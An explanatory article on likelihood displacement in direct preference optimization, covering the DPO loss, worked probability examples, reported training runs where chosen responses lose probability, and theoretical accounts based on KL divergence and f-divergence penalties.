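# Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization: Why Preferred Responses Lose Probability

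## What DPO optimises and what likelihood displacement means

Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts a language model after its main training so that its responses come closer to what people prefer. It trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and raises the model's probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers of leading models still use methods of this family extensively because they are simple.

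DPO training often lowers the probability of the chosen response. The gap between the chosen and rejected responses still widens, as intended, because the rejected response's probability falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Probabilities sum to one, so other responses gain whatever probability these two lose. This matters mainly because those other responses can be harmful. In one experiment by Razin and colleagues, training models to refuse unsafe requests made them refuse less often.

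### Tokens, logits and the probability of a response

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "learning" can be a single token but more commonly splits into "learn" and "-ing" (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

To pick the next token, a neural network first turns the prompt, plus whatever it has already written of the response, into a list of numbers called the hidden embedding. The model multiplies this by a matrix that has one row for each token in the vocabulary (the token's unembedding). The result is one score per token, the logit. A function called the softmax then converts the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

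$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose there are three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If training lowers the second logit to 0 and leaves the other two alone, the first token's probability rises to 0.79 and the third's to 0.11. All tokens share the softmax denominator, so changing one logit changes every probability.

A response is a sequence of tokens, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the prompt and the tokens before it. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$,

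$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{k} \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $\theta$ stands for its parameters, $y_k$ is the $k$-th token and $y_{<k}$ is everything before it. These products get very small. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-10}$. Researchers therefore work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum; here the log-probability is −22.3. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and a response is more likely the closer its value lies to zero.

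If a response's log-probability falls by 10, the model becomes about 22,000 times less likely to produce exactly that text. But if that fall is spread evenly over 200 tokens, each token's probability drops by only about 5%.

### Supervised fine-tuning and preference pairs

A new model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Developers then usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect prompts with good example responses and train the model to raise the log-probability of those responses. SFT has no way to mark a response as bad. Razin (2025), in a talk also titled *Unintentional Unalignment*, adds that human preferences are hard to express as a single correct answer and that high-quality responses are expensive to obtain.

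Comparisons can be easier to collect. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response recommends a polite apology, a short explanation and a new deadline. The rejected response tells the student to say that they were busy and that professors have to deal with it. A preference dataset is a large collection of such triples, each made up of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Human raters or another AI model decide which response is chosen and which is rejected.

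On-policy data are responses that developers sample from the model they are about to train, and off-policy data are responses from anywhere else, such as human writers, a public dataset or another model. Usage is somewhat loose. Lambert points out that in reinforcement learning "on-policy" means data from the exact current state of the model, whereas work on preference tuning also counts samples from the checkpoint before preference training began. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) likewise counts samples from a recent checkpoint. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) ignores origin and calls a response on-policy if its probability under the starting model exceeds some small constant. This definition is awkward because longer responses almost automatically have lower probabilities, but it does capture what matters for displacement, which is how likely a response is before training. A model's own samples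 tend to be fairly likely already, while text from other sources may start out very unlikely.

How much the data's origin affects the trained model's quality is less settled. *CroCo* (2026), a paper on multilingual preference tuning, trained EuroLLM-9B with DPO on responses from a different model, aya-3B. Scores rose by at most 1.7 points and often stayed flat or fell slightly, whereas training on EuroLLM's own responses had won in 10 of 14 settings. However, Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both released in 2025, took their chosen responses from a large Qwen model and their rejected ones from a tiny Qwen model, on the theory that the contrast between the paired responses matters more than which model wrote them.

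### The DPO loss

DPO also needs a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model, usually taken after SFT. The model being trained starts out identical to it. If the pairs are off-policy and the model that produced them is not available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first running SFT on the chosen responses and using the result as the reference, so that the reference is closer to the data.

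Write $y^+$ for the chosen response and $y^-$ for the rejected one. The DPO loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the preference dataset, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer sets. The sigmoid function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1.

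The formula comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward model to human comparisons and then train the language model to maximise reward minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for drifting from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that in the ideal solution, a response's reward equals $\beta \ln(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the standard Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer one response to another is the sigmoid of the difference between the two responses' rewards, so the prompt term cancels.

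The logarithm $\ln(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the response's log-ratio. It is positive if training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference model and negative if training has made it less likely. Multiplied by $\beta$, it is the implicit reward. The margin $m$ is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected response's log-ratio, and with it the loss for one pair shrinks to

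$$-\ln\sigma(\beta m) = \ln\left(1 + e^{-\beta m}\right).$$

The loss depends on the model only through the margin. Shifting the log-probabilities of both responses up or down by the same amount changes neither the margin nor the loss. At the start of training the model equals the reference, so every margin is zero and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ for every pair. From there, the loss falls whenever the margin grows. This can happen when the log-probability of the chosen response rises, when that of the rejected response falls, or when both fall and the rejected one falls further.

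### A three-response example

For a single prompt, the model's possible responses fall into three groups: the chosen response, the rejected response, and all others. The table compares the reference model with two trained models, policy A and policy B (a "policy" is a model regarded as a distribution over responses).

| | Chosen | Rejected | All others | Margin | Loss at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
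| Reference | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Policy A | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 | ln 4 | 0.626 |
| Policy B | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.95 | ln 4 | 0.626 |

Policy A is what one would hope for. Its log-ratio is $\ln(0.64/0.40) = 0.47$ for the chosen response and $\ln(0.16/0.40) = -0.92$ for the rejected one, a difference of 1.39, which is $\ln 4$. Under policy B the log-ratios are $\ln(0.04/0.40) = -2.30$ and $\ln(0.01/0.40) = -3.69$, and the difference is again 1.39. The two policies therefore have the same loss, although B gives the chosen response only one time in 25 and puts 95% of its probability on answers about which the data contain no information. Any policy that makes the chosen response four times as likely as the rejected one gets a loss of 0.626 here, whether the chosen response has a probability of 0.8 or one in a million.

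A developer could not tell A from B by the loss or by the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. But the chosen response's implicit reward is +0.05 under A and −0.23 under B. The standard code that Lambert reproduces computes this reward for every pair, but only records it in the training log and does not use it in the update.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a starker example of the same kind. Its reference model splits its probability evenly between the chosen and rejected responses and gives a third response none. A policy that gives the three 0.1, 0 and 0.9 reaches the lowest possible DPO loss, because the loss is minimal whenever the rejected response has probability zero and the chosen one has any probability above zero. The exact zeros make the example somewhat artificial, since a softmax with finite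 logits never produces them, but policy B shows that they are not needed. Both examples establish only that the loss allows such an outcome, and whether training reaches it is an empirical question.

### The definition of likelihood displacement

Razin and colleagues define the phenomenon by comparing the model before training, with parameters $\theta_{\text{init}}$, and after it, with parameters $\theta_{\text{fin}}$. Suppose that training has succeeded on its own terms, so that the preference loss is lower at the end than at the start. Likelihood displacement has occurred over the dataset if the average log-probability of the chosen responses has nevertheless gone down:

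$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in\mathcal{D}} \ln\pi_{\theta_{\text{fin}}}(y^+\mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in\mathcal{D}} \ln\pi_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(y^+\mid x).$$

Likelihood displacement has occurred for a particular pair if $\ln\pi_{\theta_{\text{fin}}}(y^+\mid x) < \ln\pi_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(y^+\mid x)$. In the example, policy B meets this condition and policy A does not.

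Displacement measured in individual pairs can differ from displacement averaged over a dataset. Suppose a dataset has two pairs, and the probability of the chosen response rises from 0.4 to 0.8 in one and falls from 0.4 to 0.04 in the other. The average log-probability drops by 0.8, so displacement has occurred over the dataset but in only one of the pairs. This happens because averages of logarithms give a lot of weight to steep falls. The average can also rise while the chosen responses in many pairs become less likely.

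The definition does not mention the rejected response. But when the model trains on a single pair, the loss can improve only if the margin grows, so if the loss improves while the chosen response becomes less likely, the rejected response's probability must have fallen by a larger factor. The model can therefore still rank the pair correctly during displacement, as policy B does by making the chosen response four times as likely as the rejected one. Razin and colleagues distinguish displacement from another known failure of DPO, in which the trained model still gives the rejected response the higher probability.

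Lambert calls likelihood displacement "preference displacement". *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) calls it "probability displacement" and describes it in stronger terms, as DPO's tendency to reduce the probabilities of both responses to zero. Under the definition above, any fall in the average counts, so displacement is much easier to find and, taken alone, less alarming.

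### Benign and catastrophic displacement

Under policy B the other responses gained 0.75 of the probability, but the table does not show what those responses are. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as preferable as the chosen one, for instance because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are substantially less preferable, for instance because they mean the opposite. If the chosen response is "No", moving its probability to "no" in lower case is benign, but moving it to "Yes" is catastrophic because it reverses the model's answer. Razin and colleagues found that training a model to favour "No" over "Never" often moved probability to "Yes".

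The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses can't show whether displacement is benign or catastrophic, so someone has to judge what the model now produces. Responses a little worse than the chosen one fall under neither label. How hard the judgement is depends on the task. In mathematics only a few responses are correct, so Razin and colleagues consider almost any displacement there catastrophic. Answers to unsafe requests can mostly be sorted into refusals and compliance. For open-ended requests, where many different answers are acceptable, Razin and colleagues concede that it is difficult even to describe which kinds of response gain probability.

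## What training runs show about the chosen response's probability

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with and without prior SFT on Pythia 2.8B, an open research model, using TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. With SFT first, the average implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected summaries both fell during DPO, while the margin between them grew. Without SFT, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the average for chosen summaries stayed above zero.

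Every implicit reward starts at zero, so a negative average reward for the chosen responses at the end of training means displacement. Displacement occurred in the run with SFT but not in the run without it.

Implicit rewards measure change relative to each model's own starting point. A run that begins with SFT on the chosen summaries gives them a higher initial probability, so that probability has further to fall. The summaries could still end up more likely than in the run without SFT, but implicit rewards can't show whether they did.

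Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues saw a similar contrast in a robotics task of picking objects from a bin. When they trained with CPL, a related method, implicit rewards fell if SFT came first and rose if it was skipped.

### Two other early reports

Researchers and companies already knew of the decline by then, and other papers from 2024 show that it depends on more than SFT. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, measured implicit rewards on held-out pairs, meaning pairs that the model had not trained on. They got opposite results in two settings:

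- Pythia 1.4B trained on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark in which a reward model stands in for human raters. Both responses became less likely throughout training.
- Mistral 7B trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from many different models. The chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely, although the model had gone through SFT on a separate dataset of chatbot conversations, UltraChat.

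Tajwar and colleagues think the response pairs and the size of the model explain the difference. UltraFeedback may pair a response from GPT-4 with one from the weaker GPT-3.5, and the researchers expect these responses to differ more in meaning than two samples from the same model. A larger model also has more capacity to raise the probability of one response while lowering that of the other. This explanation is plausible, but the two settings differ in model, dataset and source of responses, so comparing them can't show which of these mattered.

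One experiment varied the number of prompts separately from other factors, using a toy problem where each prompt is a single token and each response is ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. With few prompts, IPO, a close relative of DPO, raised the probability of the chosen responses and lowered that of the rejected ones, but with many prompts it lowered both probabilities.

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, instead tracked the log-probabilities of the training responses. They used Llama 2 70B Chat, which Meta had already tuned for conversation. The model wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 school-level maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. The researchers added the human-written solutions to the correct ones, then paired correct solutions with incorrect ones to make 55,000 to 60,000 pairs.

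Under plain DPO, the log-probability of the chosen GSM8K solutions fell during training. It fell more if the researchers had first run SFT on those solutions. This fits the Pythia result, but it also shows that a decline can occur without SFT on the chosen responses. Most of the solutions came from the model itself, so on-policy data don't prevent a decline either. On ARC-Challenge (science questions) and MATH (competition problems), the chosen log-probability barely rose.

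Both papers also looked at SFT on the chosen responses alone. This raised the probability of the rejected responses too, even though the model never trained on them. So the probabilities of the two responses in a pair tend to move together even when the loss doesn't link them.

### Runs in which both responses rise

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, also used the Reddit summaries, but with larger models. They trained the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B for one pass through the data, without further SFT, and plotted log-probabilities on an evaluation set.

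The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell in one run and both rose in another, most clearly towards the end. In each run, the margin between them grew, and they moved up and down together from step to step. In a comparison of different losses on Mistral 7B, both log-probabilities fell under DPO, with the rejected one falling further.

A run that raises the probability of both responses may be just as unwelcome as likelihood displacement, because the loss improves while the model becomes more likely to produce the rejected response. Yuan and colleagues point out that this is a problem if the rejected responses are unsafe.

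The drops in Yuan's runs also qualify what Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues found. The chosen summaries lost probability in Yuan's two models but not in the second Pythia model, although none of the three had SFT on the summaries before DPO. Their earlier training differed, however. Pythia had only learned to predict text, whereas Yuan's models had already learned to follow instructions and may have given good summaries a fairly high probability from the start.

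### The decline on held-out responses

Tajwar's and Yuan's measurements already suggested that the decline is not limited to the training pairs, where it could be a side effect of fitting those particular texts. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked at held-out pairs in more detail in *DPO-Shift*. They took a Llama 3 8B model that had gone through SFT on UltraChat, trained it with DPO for one pass through UltraFeedback, and compared the model before and after DPO on UltraFeedback's test split.

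Before DPO, most chosen and rejected responses had log-probabilities near the top of the range. After DPO, far fewer did. The log-probabilities had spread towards lower values, and the average had fallen for both chosen and rejected responses.

Yang and colleagues also report perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text and is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. On the held-out chosen responses, perplexity was 18.996 after DPO and 4.475 after DPO-Shift, their modified version, which gives the rejected response slightly less weight in the loss. A typical token of a chosen response therefore had a probability of about 5% under the DPO model and 22% under the DPO-Shift model. This gap is large, but because it is between two models that had both been through preference training, the evidence for displacement is still the comparison with the SFT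 model.

These results are hard to reconcile with Tajwar's. Both groups ran SFT on UltraChat and then DPO on UltraFeedback, with models of similar size, but the chosen response's probability rose in Mistral 7B and fell in Llama 3 8B. Tajwar and colleagues stress how distinct UltraFeedback's paired responses are, while Yang and colleagues give examples that are nearly identical, including one where both responses are "Female." Neither paper tests what caused the different outcomes. Model size alone is a poor explanation, because the probability of chosen GSM8K solutions also fell in a 70-billion-parameter model.

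### Recent runs on small models

Most papers show the decline only as curves, but *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives exact figures for an extreme case. GPT-2 Medium, which has about 350 million parameters, was trained for 1,000 passes (epochs) over 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies.

| Epoch | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Gap |
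|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 61 and that of the rejected responses by 178, so the gap grew by 117. More than half of the chosen responses' drop came in the first 100 epochs. The decline then slowed to about a tenth of its earlier rate but continued to the end of the run. In Tajwar's toy problem, a small dataset let the chosen responses' probability rise. Here the model trained on only 100 pairs, a thousand times each, and the chosen responses' probability still fell, so the toy result does not hold for every small dataset.

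*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports the same pattern for Pythia 410M on the same Anthropic data. After the switch from SFT to DPO, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses can fall while the model gets better at separating the two.

The effect has been widely reported. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* cites eleven papers for it, including one from Nvidia. But the list is weak evidence of how often DPO causes it, since papers written to study or fix a decline will mostly feature runs that have one. The list includes the paper by Pang and colleagues, who saw a decline on one of their three tasks.

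### Falling from a peak and falling below the start

Some papers use the term "likelihood displacement" for a different pattern. In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained InternVL3, an open model that takes images and text, on about 320,000 preference pairs of their own. The model had gone through SFT but no earlier preference training. Some of the chosen responses were image descriptions by GPT-4o. The matching rejected responses were InternVL3's own descriptions of the same images, sometimes written without seeing them.

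Under DPO, the implicit reward of the chosen responses rose for about 1,000 steps, then declined to about +2 by the end of training, while that of the rejected responses fell to about −25. Huang and colleagues call this likelihood displacement and say the probability of both responses collapses.

The chosen responses were still far more likely than under the reference model. Their implicit reward was +2, which at $\beta = 0.1$ means a log-ratio of +20, or an increase of about 10% per token for a 200-token response. Their probability had fallen from its peak, but this does not meet the formal definition of likelihood displacement, which compares only the start and end of training.

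DPO lowered the larger InternVL3 model's score on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in an image, from 88.48 to 86.89. Huang and colleagues argue that the score dropped because the chosen responses lost probability and the model fell back on guesses from language alone. Their own method, ACPO, pushes the rejected response down less once the margin is large enough. It kept the chosen reward near +10 and raised the POPE score to 89.22, which is consistent with the chosen responses' late decline in probability under DPO being harmful. But the DPO model still gave the chosen responses a higher average probability than the starting model did, so a fall below the starting probability can't explain its lower score, unless particular responses or tokens fell that far despite the higher average.

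A fall from a peak may mean that an earlier checkpoint would have kept more of the chosen response's probability, and with longer training that probability might eventually fall below its starting value. But the fall from the peak alone does not show that DPO has made the chosen response less likely than it was before training.

In the other declines described here, the chosen responses' probability fell below its starting value. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues measured change from the reference model, as did Tajwar and colleagues. Pang and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues followed log-probabilities over the run, and Yang and colleagues compared the models before and after DPO. *Gradient-Gated DPO* measures the decline from the switch to DPO, which is the right baseline. The chosen responses' probability may be at a peak when SFT ends, but preference training starts there, so any lasting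 fall from that level is displacement, even if the responses remain more likely than they were before SFT.

The table shows how the chosen response's average probability changed from the start to the end of training. All runs used DPO, except some of Yuan's, which used a closely related method.

| Study | Model | Preference data | SFT beforehand | Chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues | Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR | Yes | Down |
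| Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues | Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR | No | Up |
| Tajwar and colleagues | Pythia 1.4B | AlpacaFarm | Yes | Down |
| Tajwar and colleagues | Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | On UltraChat | Up |
| Pang and colleagues | Llama 2 70B Chat | GSM8K | Chat tuning only | Down |
| Pang and colleagues | Llama 2 70B Chat | GSM8K | On the chosen responses | Down, more steeply |
| Pang and colleagues | Llama 2 70B Chat | ARC-Challenge, MATH | Chat tuning | Barely up |
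| Yuan and colleagues | Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, Instruct versions | TL;DR | Instruction tuning only | Down in some runs, up in another |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | UltraFeedback | On UltraChat | Down |
| *Gradient-Gated DPO* | Pythia 410M | Anthropic HH | Yes | Down |
| Huang and colleagues | InternVL3 | Own image and text pairs | Yes | Up, but below its peak |

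## Why the DPO objective permits or even predicts the decline

Several researchers have tried to explain the decline from the objective alone, without following the model through training. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues argue that the chosen response is expected to lose probability when DPO follows SFT. Others have found that many of the models with the lowest loss give the chosen response hardly any probability.

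### The average log-ratio of the reference model's own responses

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues start from the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. From the reference model to the trained model, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}.$$

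This is zero if both models give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise. The fraction is the one in the log-ratio turned upside down, which flips the sign of its logarithm. So

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

The left-hand side is the average log-ratio of responses sampled from the reference model. It is zero at the start of training and becomes negative as soon as the model's distribution changes, because a logarithm falls more when a probability decreases than it rises when the probability increases by the same amount. If two responses start at probability 0.5 each and move to 0.6 and 0.4, their log-ratios are +0.18 and −0.22.

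The sign of the average log-ratio depends on which model the responses are sampled from. Averaged over the trained model's responses, the log-ratio equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the divergence that RLHF penalises, which is never negative. On average, then, training has lowered the probability of responses sampled from the reference model and raised the probability of those sampled from the trained model.

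Any training that changes the model has this effect, whether or not it uses the DPO loss, and so would a perfect solution of the RLHF problem. The identity also doesn't imply that the chosen response in particular loses probability. Under policy A in the three-response example, the average log-ratio is −0.18, but the chosen response's log-ratio is +0.47.

### From the reference model's responses to the chosen ones

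Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues acknowledge this gap and close it with the common practice of running SFT on the chosen responses before DPO. SFT raises the average log-probability of the chosen responses, which is highest when the model produces each response exactly as often as it occurs among them. If SFT gets that far, the chosen responses are in effect samples from the reference model, and any change DPO then makes to the model must lower their average log-probability, and with it their average log-ratio.

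The argument fits the Pythia runs, where the chosen summaries lost probability only after SFT, and the GSM8K runs, where SFT made the decline steeper. But it assumes that SFT matches the distribution of chosen responses. In practice SFT usually falls well short of that, so DPO can still raise the probability of the chosen responses.

The average is also over fresh samples, whereas DPO trains on a fixed set of texts. Even after perfect SFT, a model could make the chosen responses in its training set more likely while similar responses outside it lost probability. The prediction is therefore more reliable for held-out responses than for training responses.

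The DPO loss also does not determine how large the decline is. The decline equals the KL divergence, and this identity is compatible with both a negligible fall and a collapse.

For on-policy data, a little algebra shows what the identity leaves undecided. Suppose both responses in every pair are fresh samples from the reference model. Their log-ratios then average −KL, and the difference between them is the margin, so

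$$\text{average log-ratio of the chosen response} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{average margin}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

The chosen responses lose probability only if the KL divergence exceeds half the average margin, so the decline depends on how much else in the model changes while DPO separates the pairs.

### Models with a low loss and almost no probability on the chosen response

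The second argument is that a given loss value fixes only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, as policies A and B showed. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, trace the decline to this lack of a second constraint. They use a variant of DPO with softened labels, in which the target is a preference of, say, 10 to 1 instead of complete certainty, so the loss has its minimum at a finite margin.

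In their example, one solution at that minimum makes both responses more likely than under the reference model, and another makes both less likely. The two probabilities have more room to fall than to rise, because they can't add up to more than one but can both shrink towards zero.

Ordinary DPO treats each label as certain, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analyzed a simplified model that has a separate parameter for every response and is trained on pairs that share no responses. As in Xu's example, the loss is lowest when the rejected responses have no probability left, however little the chosen ones keep. A model can therefore minimize the loss while putting nearly all its probability on responses absent from the dataset.

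A larger $\beta$ does not rule these solutions out. In RLHF, $\beta$ weights the drift penalty, but in the DPO loss it only multiplies the margin $m$, and $-\ln\sigma(\beta m)$ falls towards zero as $m$ grows for any positive $\beta$. Fisch and colleagues conclude that $\beta$ can slow the approach to a degenerate solution but cannot change which solution is approached. Real training runs stop long before reaching such a solution, so $\beta$ still matters in practice. Reducing the loss for a pair to 0.1 requires a margin of about 22.5 if $\beta$ is 0.1, but only 2.25 if $\beta$ is 1.

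Fisch and colleagues argue that their simplified model is more realistic than it looks, because datasets usually contain only one or a few comparisons per prompt and language models have far more parameters than there are pairs. They expect degeneration in typical datasets unless developers add further regularisation. Their theorem doesn't establish this, because the set of best solutions also includes models that give the chosen responses nearly all the probability, and the theorem doesn't show that training favours the degenerate ones. Training a real language model also can't adjust each response's probability separately, because all responses share the same parameters.

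### A different problem that leads to the same loss

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences*, give a more specific reason to expect a decline. The RLHF problem behind DPO penalises drift from the reference model on every possible response. They consider a version that penalises drift only on the responses in the dataset. For a prompt $x$ whose dataset responses form the set $S_x$, the model should maximise

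$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\sum_{y\in S_x}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $r$ is the reward. As a goal for training this makes little sense, because the model can move any amount of probability to unseen responses without a penalty. But it leads to exactly the same DPO loss.

To see why, take an optimal solution and move a tiny amount of probability from the rejected response to the chosen one. If this improved the objective, the solution would not have been optimal, and the same goes for a move in the other direction. The two responses must therefore offer the same benefit per unit of added probability:

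$$r(x,y^+) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} + 1\right) = r(x,y^-) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)} + 1\right).$$

Rearranging shows that the difference in reward equals $\beta$ times the margin, and putting this into the Bradley-Terry model gives the DPO loss. The derivation uses only the penalties on the two responses in the pair, so it holds whether or not the other responses carry a penalty.

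If some unseen response has a reward at least as high as that of every dataset response for the same prompt, then every optimal solution gives each dataset response, chosen or rejected, at most $1/e$ (about 37%) of its reference probability.

The proof relies on the shape of the penalty. If a response has $t$ times its reference probability, its penalty is proportional to $t\ln t$, which is zero at $t=1$, negative for $0<t<1$, and lowest at $t=1/e$. In the full KL divergence, the other responses' terms always offset the negative ones, but here the terms for unseen responses are missing. If a dataset response has more than $1/e$ of its reference probability, moving the excess to the best unseen response therefore lowers the penalty without reducing the reward, so a solution with such a response can't be optimal.

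Pipano and colleagues call the assumption about rewards mild, because the dataset usually contains two responses to a prompt and countless others lie outside it. This is plausible for an essay or a summary, but less obvious for a question with a single correct answer in a fixed format. The assumption could still hold there, because it concerns the reward model's scores, and a reward model may score some odd text very highly.

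The drop to $1/e$ is only a minimum. When the unseen responses take up part of the probability, the exact solution is

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\hat r}{\beta} - 1\right)\quad\text{for } y\in S_x,$$

where $\hat r$ is the highest reward of any unseen response. If the chosen response ties with the best unseen one, its log-probability falls by 1. If the best unseen response scores one point higher, which under the Bradley-Terry model means that people would prefer it 73% of the time, the fall at $\beta=0.1$ is 11.

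Asadi, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove both results for DPO in *C2-DPO*, the published version of *C-3DPO*. Pipano and colleagues extend them to other penalties.

These results still describe only what the loss allows. The solution of the original RLHF problem, which keeps a penalty on unseen responses, fits the same loss. The loss doesn't favour one solution over the other, and it contains no rewards for unseen responses that could move probability towards the best of them. The solution of the modified problem also gives zero probability to every unseen response except the highest-scoring ones, which a softmax with finite logits can't do. Pipano and colleagues list as a limitation that their theory covers optimal solutions but not training dynamics. In the slides for their conference talk, *SquaredPO*, they are less cautious and conclude from the $1/e$ result that one can expect displacement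 in DPO.

### Two conditions on the penalty

The KL divergence belongs to a family of measures called $f$-divergences. Each applies a function $f$, with $f(1)=0$, to the ratio $t$ and averages the result over the reference model. For the KL penalty in RLHF, $f(t)=t\ln t$. Replacing $f$ gives a different DPO-style loss, and Pipano and colleagues state two conditions that a good replacement should meet.

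An $f$ is *DPO-inducing* if the derivation above still works and turns the optimal solution into a loss on pairs. This requires every response to keep some probability at the optimum. If the slope of $f$ has a limit as $t$ approaches zero, the condition holds exactly when that limit is minus infinity, because giving a response its first bit of probability then always improves the objective. Earlier work also required $f$ to be convex (curved upwards everywhere), but this is unnecessary.

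A function $f$ is *displacement-resistant* if its minimum is at $t=1$ or above. The $1/e$ in the DPO result is the value of $t$ that minimizes $t\ln t$. For a function with a unique minimum at some $c$ below 1, the same proof shows that the probability falls to at most $c$ times the reference probability.

| Function $f(t)$ | Where it comes from | DPO-inducing | Lowest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t\ln t$ | KL divergence, DPO | Yes | 0.37 |
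| $\tfrac12(t-1)^2 + t\ln t$ | χPO, a variant of DPO | Yes | 0.57 |
| $\tfrac12(t-1)^2$ | χ² divergence | No | 1 |
| $\tfrac12(\ln t)^2$ | SquaredPO | Yes | 1 |

Pipano and colleagues prove that displacement resistance is necessary for avoiding the decline, but not that it is sufficient. In their experiments, chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, the method they built on the last function, though less than under DPO.

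### Displacement without SFT and with a single pair

Skipping SFT on the chosen responses did not prevent displacement in some of Yuan's runs on Reddit summaries, or when Pipano and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same kind of data, which is evidence against SFT being the cause. In the Llama run, 99.6% of the chosen summaries that had lost probability after one epoch of DPO kept losing it in each of the next three. The figure was only 36% when they trained the smaller Qwen2 0.5B on UltraFeedback. The GSM8K runs are weaker evidence against SFT being the cause, because most of the chosen solutions were the model's own samples and the KL identity partly applies to them even without SFT.

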